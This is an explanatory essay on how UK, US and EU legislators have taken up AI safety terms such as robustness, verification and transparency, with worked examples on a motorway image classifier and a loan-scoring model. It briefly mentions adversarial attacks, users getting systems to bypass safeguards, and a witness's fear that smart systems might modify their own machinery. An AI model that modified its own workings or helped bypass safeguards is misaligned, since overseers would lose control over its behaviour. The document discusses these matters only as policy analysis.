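# How UK, US and EU legislators have used technical AI safety concepts since 2016

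## How expert evidence reaches a law in the UK, the US and the EU

Since 2016, legislative committees in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have asked researchers and company staff to explain how artificial intelligence (AI) can fail and what to do about it. Many of the witnesses' ideas came from AI safety, the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage when they do not. In this field, "robustness" means how well a system keeps working when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from, or when someone has chosen those inputs to make it fail. "Alignment" means the extent to which a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

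Some of this vocabulary has since appeared in bills and statutes, though not always with the researchers' meaning. Either way, it is not clear that the hearings had much influence, since legislators also listen to lobbyists, civil servants and expert groups, and read the news. Tracing a word from a hearing to a law requires knowing who hears the evidence in each system and who writes the law, because they are often different people.

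### Training and programming

Many misunderstandings in these hearings arise from how modern AI systems are made. In ordinary software, a person writes the rules. For example, a programmer might write a spam filter rule that sends any message containing the words "lottery winner" to the bin, and anyone who wants to know why a message disappeared can find that line.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the wanted one, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) is the average error on the training examples, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The House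 of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) tells members of Parliament more briefly that the algorithms "learn specific concepts for themselves, without being explicitly programmed", by finding a statistical rule that connects inputs with correct outputs.

Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the general shape of the function. They do not write the rule that comes out, and usually they cannot read it off the numbers afterwards. So a legislator who asks which instruction made a model misbehave is asking for something that does not exist. A law telling developers to "program" a model never to do a thing has a similar problem, because developers can only train towards that result and then test for it. (They can also wrap the model in ordinary software that blocks certain outputs, so such a law would not be quite empty.)

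### Select committees at Westminster

A departmental select committee of the House of Commons examines the spending, administration and policy of one government department. The House appoints about a dozen members of Parliament to each committee, none of them ministers. The House of Lords also has select committees, and joint committees include members of both Houses.

A select committee inquiry begins with a call for written evidence on a list of questions, which anyone may answer. The committee publishes the submissions, gives each a reference number, and invites some people to answer questions in person, usually in panels. It then agrees a report with conclusions and recommendations. The formal process ends when the government replies in writing, by convention within two months. A select committee cannot introduce or amend a bill. In the Commons, most bills go to a separate committee set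 up only for that bill, and the government's majority normally decides what stays in the bill.

The UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee launched an inquiry in March 2016 after it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses, visited the AI company Google DeepMind in London, and published its report on 12 October 2016. The report covers jobs, skills and research funding as well as ethics and law, and spends about a page on verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification is what is needed). The report's main institutional proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles and advise the government. According to the publication list of UK Parliament's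 *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the government published its response on 16 January 2017.

This procedure is well documented. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of the first session on 24 May, every question is numbered, from Q1 to Q82. Jim Dowd, a Labour member, started at Q13 with public fear of machines "that we may not be able to control", moved at Q16 to the checking of software that keeps learning, and asked at Q17 who should set the standards. The report's footnotes cite the evidence by question number. For example, when the committee quoted the complaint that technology can seem to be "on a relentless track", it cited Q64 and named the speaker, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. It is therefore fairly easy to trace how a UK select committee's report used a witness's words, but harder to find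 out what happened to the report afterwards.

### Congress and the state legislatures

Committees of the US Congress also hear evidence, but they help write law too. A witness normally submits a written statement beforehand and summarises it aloud, and then members take turns questioning the panel. Members may later send follow-up questions, called "questions for the record", which the witness answers in writing. These answers are often more precise than anything said at the hearing because the witness has had time to prepare them, perhaps with a lawyer's help.

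The same members can then hold a "markup", a meeting where they go through a bill, vote on changes to its wording and decide whether to send it to the full chamber. A senator who hears a useful definition at a hearing could therefore put it into a bill the next week. This usually doesn't happen, because many hearings concern no particular bill and most bills never leave committee. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

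The first Senate hearing in this history had no bill attached either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) promised "a broad overview" of the subject before the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness on 30 November 2016, under the title "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The five witnesses were:

- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who also co-chaired the Partnership on AI, an industry body
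- Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University
- Andrew Futreal, a genomics professor at the MD Anderson Cancer Center
- Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, then a research laboratory barely a year old
- Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The claim that Congress had never before held a hearing on AI alone comes from *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the office of Sen. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing. Cruz opened with economic growth, changes to the workplace, privacy and competition from China. The closest he came to technical safety was a closing mention of "potential threats", and the witnesses raised the safety questions instead.

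State legislatures work in broadly the same way, with a governor who may sign or veto bills. Their committees often take testimony on a named bill, so a witness can argue about a particular clause to the people about to vote on it. City councils also hold hearings, but they can change only city law.

### The European Parliament

In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can then amend the proposal, which becomes law only if both agree on the same text. A committee of the Parliament may therefore use expert evidence either before the Commission proposes a law or while the Parliament is considering amendments.

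Before the Commission proposes a law, the committee can hold hearings and draft a report asking for one. If the full Parliament adopts the report, it becomes a resolution, which is not binding, although the Commission must give reasons if it declines a formal request for legislation. An early example is the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members asked for a directive (a law that national parliaments then write into national law) with common definitions of smart robots, a register for advanced ones and possibly compulsory insurance. They also wanted the Commission to explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines, and they considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. No robotics directive followed, and none of the resolution's wording became law.

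The committee has much more power once the Commission has made a proposal. It drafts amendments and appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads work on the file. After the Parliament settles its position, its negotiators bargain with the Council in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, shows how much a proposal can change during this process. The Commission proposed it in 2021 as a set of rules that varied with an AI system's level of risk. The Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

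Expert evidence is harder to trace in the EU than in the UK or the US. The European Parliament streams its committee hearings but seldom publishes full transcripts, and the decisive negotiations take place in private. EU laws also open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the articles but create no duties, so a researcher's phrase may appear in an EU law without binding anyone.

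### Where the legal texts stand

The table gives the main texts and their status in early December 2026.

| Text | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Civil law rules on robotics | Non-binding resolution, February 2017 | Never became a directive |
| EU: AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | Law | In force since 1 August 2024; applies in stages until 2 August 2028 |
| EU: Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 | Law amending the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026 |
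| California: SB 1047 | Bill | Vetoed by the governor in September 2024 |
| California: SB 53 | State law | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | State law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York: "RAISE Act 2.0" | Proposal | Not law |
| Illinois: SB 315 | State law | Takes effect in 2027 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Pending bill | Before the House of Lords in October 2026 |

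The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but most of its duties were set to apply later. The bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, though without fines for the providers of those models. Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

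That date was only partly met. In practice, the rules for high-risk systems depend on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the rules. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The delay matters for the legal meaning of technical words, because much of the detail behind a word like "robustness" will be in the standards rather than the Act.

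The postponement came through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the plenary's approval in June, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation is dated 8 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to the National Law Review's summary, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment or policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. High-risk AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models, where most of the safety researchers' vocabulary appears, already applies.

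The United States has no equivalent at federal level. 張 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, found no public law from the current Congress up to 4 November 2026 that sets general rules for private AI systems. The states have acted instead. President Trump warned them not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly ignoring the warning, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. All three laws centre on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting.

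According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A proposed successor, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing resources.

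The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned bills, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models (Taylor Wessing, *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*). The speech of 13 May 2026 contained no such bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). Select committees have since pressed the government on the issue. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. The committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

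Ministers have not accepted the case for a bill now. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common international principles first and has set no timetable for domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued to the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

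The UK bill that comes closest to putting AI safety concepts into law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with essential services such as energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to make the regime cover "loss of control risks", the danger that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A week later the government tabled an amendment, though Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as concerning AI cyber security incidents.

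### Four outcomes and four signs of influence

After a witness presents a technical concept to a committee, the concept can be *taken up*, meaning that it reaches a report, bill or statute with its technical meaning largely intact. It can be *changed in meaning*, when the word enters the legal text but names something different from what researchers mean by it. A crude example would be a clause requiring "robust record-keeping", where "robust" only means thorough. A concept can also be *misread*, when a legislator's question or a committee's report misstates what the concept means or what the witness said. Or it can be *ignored*, and leave no trace in the committee's questions, its report or any later legal text. The outcome can vary by place, and one committee may misread a concept that another legislature takes up correctly years later.

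None of these outcomes tells us why it happened. A definition may survive into a statute because a witness explained it well, but equally because a company sent it to the drafters or because they copied another law. Four signs help to separate the cases:

1. The testimony came before the legal wording.
2. The testimony and the legal text share wording.
3. Legislators credit the witness.
4. Rival sources, such as lobbying, expert groups, incidents or earlier laws, can be excluded.

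These signs of influence differ in strength. The first, expert testimony on the subject, is necessary but weak, because by now someone has testified about nearly everything. Shared wording is strong evidence when the phrase is unusual, but not when the whole field uses it. Credit may be only a courtesy, and its absence proves little because bills have no footnotes. Ruling out other explanations would be the most convincing sign but is the hardest to get, partly because the same expert may testify in public, advise a ministry and work for a company that has its own lobbyists.

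A recent episode at Westminster shows how signs of influence can conflict, though it led to a statement of policy, not a law. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. He set out principles for advanced AI that included human control, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, and independent verification (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026, Q3). Liam Byrne, whose committee had published *Guardrails for growth* twelve days earlier, replied that these principles echoed many of his committee's own. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne described them as principles the prime minister had "picked up".

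The timing fits, and the wording overlaps, since the committee's ten gaps include independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting. But Narayan had raised independent verification and the reporting of near misses in the October statement, five weeks before the committee's report, so the report cannot have introduced either idea to the government, though evidence the committee heard earlier might have. Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, which had written to him the day before, and conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. Byrne's claim therefore has the first sign and a weak form of the second, but lacks the third. It does badly on the fourth because the prime minister himself named rival sources.

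## Robustness and verification

Witnesses at the 2016 hearings in London and Washington raised robustness and verification, and the word "robustness" has since appeared in an American statute and a European one. Researchers use the word for two different kinds of failure, and the European statute addresses most of one kind under a different term.

### One classifier, three scores

Suppose a company builds an image classifier for motorway cameras. The model identifies what is on the road, such as a stopped car, a person or a fallen load, so that the control room can close the lane. The engineers trained it on photographs taken in clear weather. It gets 95 of 100 new clear-weather photographs right, but only 60 of 100 taken in fog and snow. An attacker then alters the pixels of the 100 clear-weather photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing changes that push the model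 towards a wrong answer. The model now gets 5 right. These numbers are made up, but an undefended classifier can easily do this badly.

The 95 is the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of photographs, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to photograph i, and yᵢ is the right answer. The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The 60 comes from the same formula with different photographs. Researchers call this natural robustness, or robustness to distribution shift: nobody is trying to fool the model, but conditions have moved away from those of its training. The 5 measures adversarial robustness, which needs a stricter formula:

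adversarial accuracy = (1/n) Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The attacker may make any change up to size ε to a photograph, and the model gets credit for that photograph only if its answer is correct under every such change. No real attacker can try every change, so a measured score of 5 is an upper limit on the model's true score, and a better attack might lower it to 0.

A robustness score means little unless engineers also report the test conditions, such as the weather or the maximum size of an adversarial perturbation (ε). *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". It compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team attacked a kidney cancer model with six adversarial methods. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital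 in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams tested robustness, but neither test would have detected the kind of problem the other team examined.

Reliability is a separate property. A reliable system keeps doing its job under stated conditions for a stated time, so a classifier that scores 95 on clear days every month for two years is reliable on clear days, even if it does badly in fog. Cybersecurity means protecting a system and its data from people who want to misuse or damage them. It overlaps with adversarial robustness, since altering pixels is an attack, but it also covers theft of the model, which doesn't change any of the three scores.

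Suppose the contract asks for at least 90 correct answers on 100 clear-weather photographs. A model that gets 95 right passes verification. But the specification would fail validation for a motorway in the Scottish Highlands, where the buyer needs a model that copes with fog. Computer scientists often use "verification" in a stronger sense, to mean a mathematical proof that a program can never do some stated thing, whatever the input. A test on 100 photographs is much weaker evidence. Even for ordinary accuracy, a score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 89 to 98 per cent.

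### Jim Dowd's questions

The transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for 24 May 2016 shows the Labour MP Jim Dowd coming close to several of these distinctions. He asked about the public's fear of losing control (Q13), and Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK answered that people would trust the technology once they saw that "you can verify and validate" it. Dowd then said the case needed a stronger basis than a mediocre driver being better than a bad one (Q14). Rob Buckingham, who ran the Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, replied that the real test would come when driverless cars cost less to insure.

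In Q15, Dowd asked how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts is learning "what was intended". Stephen Muggleton, representing the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said engineers needed a testing method that located the exact point of failure so that they could retrain the system.

Dowd observed, at Q16, that even static software, which does not change after release, is rarely free of faults, and asked how there could be adequate safeguards for "active systems". Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, partly disagreed about static software. He said engineers willing to pay for the tools could now largely check its safety properties (a bad thing never happens) and its liveness properties (a required thing eventually happens). He agreed with Dowd about systems that adapt, saying that scientists "do not really know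 how to do" this "in its general form" and so it needed basic research.

Models that keep learning are difficult to verify because each update changes their parameters. If engineers check a model on Monday and it updates overnight, Monday's result does not cover Tuesday's model, which is a different function. They could test again after every update or limit how far the parameters may move, and either might be enough in particular cases. A general method would have to prove that a property holds for every set of parameters the model could learn.

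Nelson agreed with Jennings but added that some people call this "the black box problem", which is a different difficulty. A black box is a system whose workings nobody can read, though engineers can still test it. If a system keeps changing, engineers might be able to read its current version and still have no guarantee about the next one.

Dowd's last two questions were about who should write standards for verification and validation. Buckingham said at Q17 that there should be standards and that they would come "through existing routes". At Q18 he added that public bodies would generally write them, sometimes starting from private standards. Nobody asked what such a standard could contain, although Jennings had just told the committee that no general method existed.

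The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's October report gave the subject three paragraphs (39 to 41) before turning to a "kill switch". Paragraph 39 explains why systems need checking and quotes Muggleton's answer to Q15. Paragraph 40 covers the same ground as Jennings's answer but draws on written evidence. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, had written that "no clear paths exist" for verifying and validating autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University that traditional software verification "cannot extend to these situations". In paragraph 41 Michael Osborne, a witness at a later session (Q110), complains that researchers had pursued slightly better performance and treated interpreting their algorithms as a secondary goal, though he thought this was improving.

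The committee used the concept in its report without changing its meaning, but made no recommendation about it. In paragraph 72, after judging that it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulation, the committee put verification and validation first in a list of ethical issues that "require ongoing monitoring". In paragraph 73 it recommended the standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The chapter does not recommend the basic research that Jennings wanted, or a standard for checking systems that learn.

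### Horvitz and the open world

Six months later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave a US Senate subcommittee a more technical account. His written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), included a passage headed "Safety and robustness in the open world". He used "open world" to mean the conditions a system operates in after it leaves the laboratory or test site, including "unknown unknowns" that its designers never modelled. Fog is a mild example because engineers can anticipate it.

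Horvitz used "robustness" broadly. His examples of costly behaviour included attacks on parts of a system and unforeseen situations, and he mentioned the fear that smart systems might modify their own machinery. He described verification as techniques that "prove constraints on behaviors", either before a system runs or by monitoring it as it runs. He also described methods from control theory that can assure safe operation "at a specified tolerated probability of failure", provided that the assumptions about the world hold.

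That phrase would have been useful to anyone drafting a law, because it makes a requirement measurable: under conditions A, the probability of failure must be no more than p. It also shows how much testing a requirement would take. Suppose a regulator allowed the motorway classifier one mistake per 1,000 photographs in fog. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of running n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, engineers need (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests, or some 3,000 foggy photographs without a single mistake. They would then have to repeat the tests for snow, and the results would not cover conditions they hadn't thought of.

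Horvitz thought "best practices" might be needed on testing, trials and reporting, but he did not ask the senators for any such number. He made recommendations on research funding, government datasets, privacy and worker training, and suggested that formal industry standards on ethical issues might make sense later. His statement and the Commons report both cite a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

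### A duty to define the words

The House Science Committee approached robustness and verification through measurement. On 26 June 2019, at its hearing on the societal and ethical implications of AI, Jack Clark of OpenAI argued for more government work on measuring and assessing AI systems. In March 2020 the committee's Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Congress included it in that year's defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021.

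The Act gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework must establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, security, robustness, validation and verification. The researchers' vocabulary is therefore in the operative text of a federal law, but only as terms for NIST to define, and this provision does not require companies to make their systems robust.

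NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Following an international standard, the framework defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, among its security concerns. Under NIST's definitions, the classifier's result of 60 is mainly about robustness, while its result of 5 is mainly about security.

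The hearings probably contributed little of this wording. Clark's evidence came before the bill, but an executive order of February 2019 had already told NIST to plan for standards supporting "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. Some of the committee's most relevant evidence came after the law. Elham Tabassi of NIST spoke to a House Science subcommittee about the framework in September 2022, when the agency was already drafting it.

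### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU went further and made robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the AI Act. The motorway classifier would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it names adversarial examples. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

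| Test | Correct out of 100 | Researchers' term | Word in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95 | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Fog and snow | 60 | Natural robustness | Robustness (paragraph 4) |
| Attacker alters the pixels | 5 | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck read Article 15 as covering unintended causes under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, however, also includes under robustness people who "deliberately attempt to bypass or subvert its safeguards". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise places both gradual changes in the data and adversarial attacks under technical robustness, and matches them with methods such as stress testing and deliberately injecting faults.

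Nolte and colleagues have the stronger argument on altered pixels, because paragraph 5 names that kind of attack. A harder case is a user with a valid account whose prompts get a system to bypass its safeguards. That user may not be an "unauthorised third party", which gives some support to the wider reading. The provider has to deal with both kinds of failure under either reading, so the change is in the word "robustness", which now covers about half of what researchers mean by it. The law still covers the other half under "cybersecurity".

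The larger uncertainty is how much robustness Article 15 requires. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article, six of them about the system's technical properties, but the article sets no threshold for any of them. It asks for an "appropriate" level. Recital 74, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, links that word to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8 repeats both tests in binding text. The classifier's score of 5 might therefore be lawful if the best comparable models scored 8 under the same attack, but very hard to defend if they scored 50.

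Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", where the Commission's 2021 draft said only "resilient". Nolte and colleagues point out the tension between this and an "appropriate" level. The difference could matter in practice because making a model more stable can reduce its ordinary accuracy, a trade-off that Tamponi and colleagues describe for adversarial attacks. Suppose engineers could raise the fog score from 60 to 80 only by letting the clear-weather score fall from 95 to 88. They should probably do so if the system must be "as resilient as possible", but would have a choice if it need only be resilient to an "appropriate" level.

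The Act does require providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (paragraph 3), along with the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested (Article 13). So the buyer of the motorway system should learn about the fog, but no article sets a minimum above 60. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to set a level. The provider therefore decides first what level is acceptable, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

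### The missing standard

European standards are the main way to define "appropriate" more precisely. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, according to Tamponi and colleagues. The Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures, and for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

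Their joint committee has since split accuracy and robustness into separate parts of a larger standard. A plan dated May 2025, in the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from the German standards body DIN, has them together as Part 2. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry in the catalogue of the standards project StandICT.eu now lists transparency as Part 2 and accuracy as Part 4. Robustness has become Part 5. DIN lists no draft for that part and gives a starting date of 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was originally due to apply. Some text from the old Part 2 may well carry over, but robustness was not among the main European AI drafts that Luxembourg's standards portal listed in July 2026 in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

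The reshuffle has already made some official advice out of date. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published a non-binding guide to robustness for companies to use until the European standards are ready. It directs readers to the draft "Part 2: Accuracy and Robustness", but Part 2 now covers transparency.

Work on deliberate attacks is further along. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. The draft covers adversarial examples and, according to the summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical solution achieves a given security goal. There will probably be a European standard relevant to the classifier's figure of 5 before there is one for its figure of 60, although criteria for judging a defence do not necessarily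 set a pass mark.

International standards do not fill the gap either. One that the European bodies have already adopted describes robustness, according to Tamponi and colleagues, as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. A newer draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, sets out statistical methods for assessing a network. These would help an engineer measure the 60 but would not settle whether 60 is enough.

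In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards by letting a draft that does well in public consultation skip the formal vote, with the drafters dealing with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it, and the presumption of compliance attaches only if the Commission accepts it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

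The EU's legislators responded by postponing the deadline. In the agreed text of the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the European Union (2026) cited the "delayed preparation of standards". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason, that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules start to apply. The postponement allows more time to work out what the duty in paragraph 1 means, but the duty's wording is unchanged, as the current text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* shows.

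### The case for vague wording

There is a decent case for the law to say "appropriate" instead of setting a figure, and to leave the detail to engineers. A figure that suits a motorway camera would be wrong for a system that ranks job applicants, and one that was demanding in 2021 could be easy to meet by 2026. Technical committees can revise a standard themselves, whereas changing an article of the law requires the Parliament and the Council to agree again.

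In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government made "safety, security and robustness" the first of five principles for AI and asked existing regulators to apply them, without creating a new legal duty. The medicines and aviation regulators can therefore define robustness differently, which suits a property that depends so much on context. But a company doesn't break the law merely by failing to meet the principle, so a regulator has to use some other legal power to act against it.

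Tamponi and colleagues accept that the statute must be general, but object that the planned standards are too general as well, so providers who turn to them for an answer will find more wording to interpret. The catalogue entry for the accuracy standard supports this objection so far, describing the document as "not specific to any particular sector". They also doubt that standards can keep up with the technology, because a benchmark can be obsolete within months. They propose a general standard with more specific ones beneath it for each field, and a shared repository of tests that the standards bodies would keep current.

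The history of Article 15 weakens the argument that lawmakers had to leave the detail to standards bodies because standards move faster than statutes. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was law by the following July. The standards bodies have had their request since May 2023 and have not yet published a robustness standard. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Omnibus did not change the duty in paragraph 1, and a fight over a numerical threshold would have taken much longer.

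It also matters who sets a numerical requirement, because members of the European Parliament who voted for one would at least have to defend it in public. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the AI standards process, and the complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the joint committee.

Lawmakers could have required something more specific than "appropriate" without fixing a number. In the form Horvitz described in 2016, a statute could require each provider to state the conditions its system must cope with and the failure rate it will tolerate in them, then show by testing that the system meets that rate. The standards could set the figures for each field as they became available. Article 13 already requires part of this, since providers must state the level they tested.

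## Three meanings of transparency

Witnesses and legislators have used "transparency" to mean disclosure, interpretability or explanation. Disclosure is information that a company publishes or reports about its models, tests and incidents, such as how badly a system performs in fog. Interpretability means understanding how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. An explanation is a reason that someone gives a person for one particular automated decision. Recent American laws on advanced AI mostly require disclosure, but many of the witnesses who first asked for transparency wanted something else.

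### The refused loan

An online lender turns down a woman's application for £8,000. It scores applicants with a formula and lends to anyone who gets at least 340 points:

score = 300 + 2 × (income in thousands of pounds) + 10 × (years at current address) − 60 × (missed payments in the past year)

She earns £24,000, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment, so she scores 300 + 48 + 20 − 60 = 308. Anyone at the lender can see that the missed payment lowered her score from 368, so the scoring is completely interpretable to the lender. But the lender tells her by email only that it cannot offer her a loan, and it publishes nothing about its scoring.

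A year later the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations. This one has 400,000 parameters. It estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. The woman applies again with the same details and gets 14 per cent. Nobody can find the reason by looking at the parameters, but an employee can run the network again with one input changed. Without the missed payment the estimate falls to 7 per cent, so the lender writes to tell her that it would have lent to her if her record had not shown a missed payment. She now has an explanation, and she can dispute the payment record if it is wrong.

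Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If f(x) is the network's estimate for applicant x, the employee looks for an applicant x′, as close to x as possible, for whom f(x′) ≤ 0.10. The search uses only the network's outputs, so it works even on a model that nobody understands. A weakness is that several different changes may work, and the lender chooses which one to mention. For example, raising her income to £31,000 might also bring the estimate below 10 per cent.

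A rival lender with a similar network publishes forty pages describing the loans the network learned from, its error rates for men and women, and a fault last spring that led it to wrongly refuse 900 people. A journalist could learn a lot from this. But a refused applicant still gets a standard email, and the rival's engineers cannot tell how their network reaches its decisions either.

### AlphaGo at Westminster

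The best-known opaque machine of 2016 was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March. It won one game with a move so odd that commentators assumed a malfunction. Two months later, at the first hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Stephen Muggleton said that after such a match "the only person who can explain what happened is the human being" (Q2). He objected that neural networks had no built-in way to communicate with people, so the kind of transparency he wanted was explanation.

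The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. At Q63 he said researchers could understand "the underlying algorithms but not how they are making decisions". He recalled an earlier panellist, probably Muggleton, saying that nobody really knew how AlphaGo had outplayed the best human. This complaint is about interpretability, and it would still apply if a program could offer a plausible reason for a move but nobody knew how it had actually chosen it.

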